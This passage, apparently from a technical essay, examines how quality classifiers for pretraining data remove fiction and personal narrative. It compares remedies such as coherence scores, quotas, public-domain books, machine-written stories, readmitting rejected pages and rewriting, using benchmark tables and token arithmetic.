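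It's also unclear what kind of fiction the DCLM filter keeps. It was trained mostly on chatbot conversations, so it may give higher scores to stories that read as if a chatbot wrote them, with tidy paragraphs and a lesson at the end. Reading a few hundred of the stories it keeps would settle this.

### Scores for coherence and information

Aynetdinov and colleagues looked through pages that had scored low for educational value and found that quite a few contained useful information, although they weren't written to teach. They added scores for coherence (1 to 3) and information value (1 to 4), had a Llama model rate 500,000 German pages, and trained a small classifier for each score. For educational value, they reused the FineWeb-Edu prompt.

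The coherence scale should suit conventional fiction. Its top mark is for text with complete sentences, logical paragraphs and few interruptions, and most published short stories fit that description. The invented novel opening about the ferry would probably get a 3, and the fan fiction a 2 because of the author's note. Stream of consciousness would do badly, since "non-linear trains of thought" earn a 1.

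The scale for information value is much harsher on personal writing. Under its prompt, "personal opinions or experiences without solid foundations" don't count as valuable. The blog post about the two sisters would surely get a 1, and the memoir might get a 2 for its sentence on dialysis. As in the section on the original prompt, these scores are inferred from the prompt's wording. The team kept only pages that scored a 4, the mark for exceptional insight into a subject.

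The study gives no count of stories, but it includes a relevant test, LAMBADA, in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage from a novel. This usually requires keeping track of who is present and what has happened. The study used a new German translation of the test. All the models had 350 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with text repeated where a filter left too little.

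| Filter | Pages kept | Average on six tests | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | – | 34.4 | 33.5 |
| Coherence | 61% | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Information value | 9% | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Educational value | 6% | 38.6 | 36.5 |
| All three | 5% | 39.2 | 37.6 |

Every filter improved the LAMBADA score, presumably because a random sample of the German web contains a lot of broken text. The educational filter improved it least. The coherence filter gave nearly the best LAMBADA score while keeping ten times as many pages, but it produced only about half the average gain of educational filtering. With 5,150 passages and one run per filter, a two-point gap between filters is about the largest that chance could produce.

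The best LAMBADA score, 40.4, came from a model trained on another team's German selection, which favours pages resembling knowledge tests and instruction data. That selection works on much the same principle as the DCLM filter, so the result fits the evidence from English that such filters keep more stories. However, the score doesn't show that the German selection contains more stories.

The coherence score might be most useful inside a quota, though no published experiment has tested this. A builder could reserve 2% of the corpus for creative writing and fill that share with coherent stories, whether or not they teach anything.

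### Books and machine-written stories

Stories can also come from outside the filtered web. To raise a format's share from s to t in a corpus of N tokens, the builder has to add

x = N × (t − s) ÷ (1 − t)

tokens of it. For FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion tokens and about 1.3% creative writing, getting back to 1.9% takes about 8 billion tokens, or 61,000 novels. Reaching the DCLM selection's 5.4% takes 56 billion tokens, or about 430,000 novels. A small experiment of 29 billion tokens needs only about 1,400 novels to get back to 1.9%.

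Books out of copyright are free, and Project Gutenberg has more than 70,000, though many are not fiction. Using all of its novels would go a good part of the way to 1.9%. In the United States, the public domain now includes books published up to 1930, so the daily life they describe is dated, and few developers would want a model to absorb some of their views on marriage, race and empire uncritically. They include plenty of diaries and memoirs, but none that describe life online.

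Licensed fiction can be recent, but it costs money, and an open project such as FineWeb-Edu usually can't redistribute it. Publishers also tend to choose novels that sell, so a licensed collection could have plenty of crime and romance but almost none of the amateur first-person writing found on blogs.

A corpus can include machine-written stories, as Cosmopedia already does. These can be in any genre and as numerous as the budget allows. Those in the first person describe events that nobody lived through, and models tend to reuse the same names, settings and jobs. A model trained on these stories would also learn the generating model's mistakes about people.

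There is little evidence on how adding fiction affects test scores, and it is slightly negative. In the Norwegian comparison described earlier, adding fiction lowered the average score by 1.4%. Aynetdinov and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they added 6 billion tokens of news to their strictest German selection. The model's score on LAMBADA rose from 42.8 to 44.7. But the model with news also trained on 15% more tokens and could handle longer passages, so the news may not have caused the improvement.

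The most readily available source of narrative is the text that educational scoring removed. A builder who already has FineWeb needs only format labels to find it. If FineWeb has the same share of creative writing as the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, it contains about 285 billion tokens of creative writing, of which only about 16 billion pass at a threshold of 3. Readmitting 3% of the rejected creative writing would restore its original share in the filtered corpus. This would bring back the web's own mix of periods, genres and voices, including fan fiction and blogs, which no publisher's list would supply.

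### Rewriting rejected pages

Corpus builders already rewrite web text on a large scale. Emami Gohari and colleagues report that a model produced 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens by rephrasing other pages. Rewriting can get a story past the educational filter. The cup-of-tea note, for example, passed when it was rewritten in the style of Wikipedia.

The loss is clearest in the example Johnson and colleagues use to explain their features, a job interview in which the writer's hands start shaking. An encyclopedia might say, "Interview panels may be larger than applicants expect, and nervousness can cause trembling." This keeps the information but loses the viewpoint, because nobody notices the panel any more, and the change of state, because nobody recovers and gets through the first question. It also loses the sequence, because by the team's rules a sentence about what may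 happen to applicants in general contains no events. This is an inference from the team's definitions, as they didn't test rewritten pages.

A lighter rewrite would leave the story unchanged and add a few comprehension questions before it, within the text the classifier scores. This would probably get the story through the filter, but developers would be circumventing their own filter, and exempting the story would be simpler.

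### The designs compared

The estimates of creative writing's share in this table rest on the assumptions given above.

| Design | What it preserves | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 2 | Somewhat more of every kind of page; creative writing at perhaps 1.5% | About half of the test gain over FineWeb | Good on scores, with repeat runs; no count of narrative |
| Either-or filter (GneissWeb) | Probably far more stories in total; share unknown | No loss against FineWeb-Edu on average | Good on scores, with repeat runs; no count of narrative |
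| Quotas tuned to MMLU and HellaSwag | Blogs and social life; creative writing falls to 0.3% | Format and topic labels, plus about 360 GPU-hours for each set of categories | Test gain of 2 points from single runs; shares published |
| Quotas set to protect stories | Whatever share the builder chooses, if the labels are right | Format labels; 0.6% of the text to restore creative writing | Arithmetic only |
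| 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | Creative writing at about 2.9%; most blogs and comments | Little or nothing on average | Trained and released by Ben Allal and colleagues; share is arithmetic |
| Coherence score | Probably most conventional prose, including fiction | About half of the average gain from educational scoring | One German study; no count of stories |
| Books or machine-written stories | Fiction, but not the web's range of voices | 8 billion tokens to restore creative writing; licences for recent books | Mixed results on scores |
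| Readmitting rejected stories | The web's own fiction, fan fiction and blogs | Format labels and a check for broken text | Arithmetic only |
| Encyclopedic rewriting | Names, dates and facts | Viewpoint and sequence, plus a model run on every page | Shown to raise educational scores; loss of narrative is inferred |
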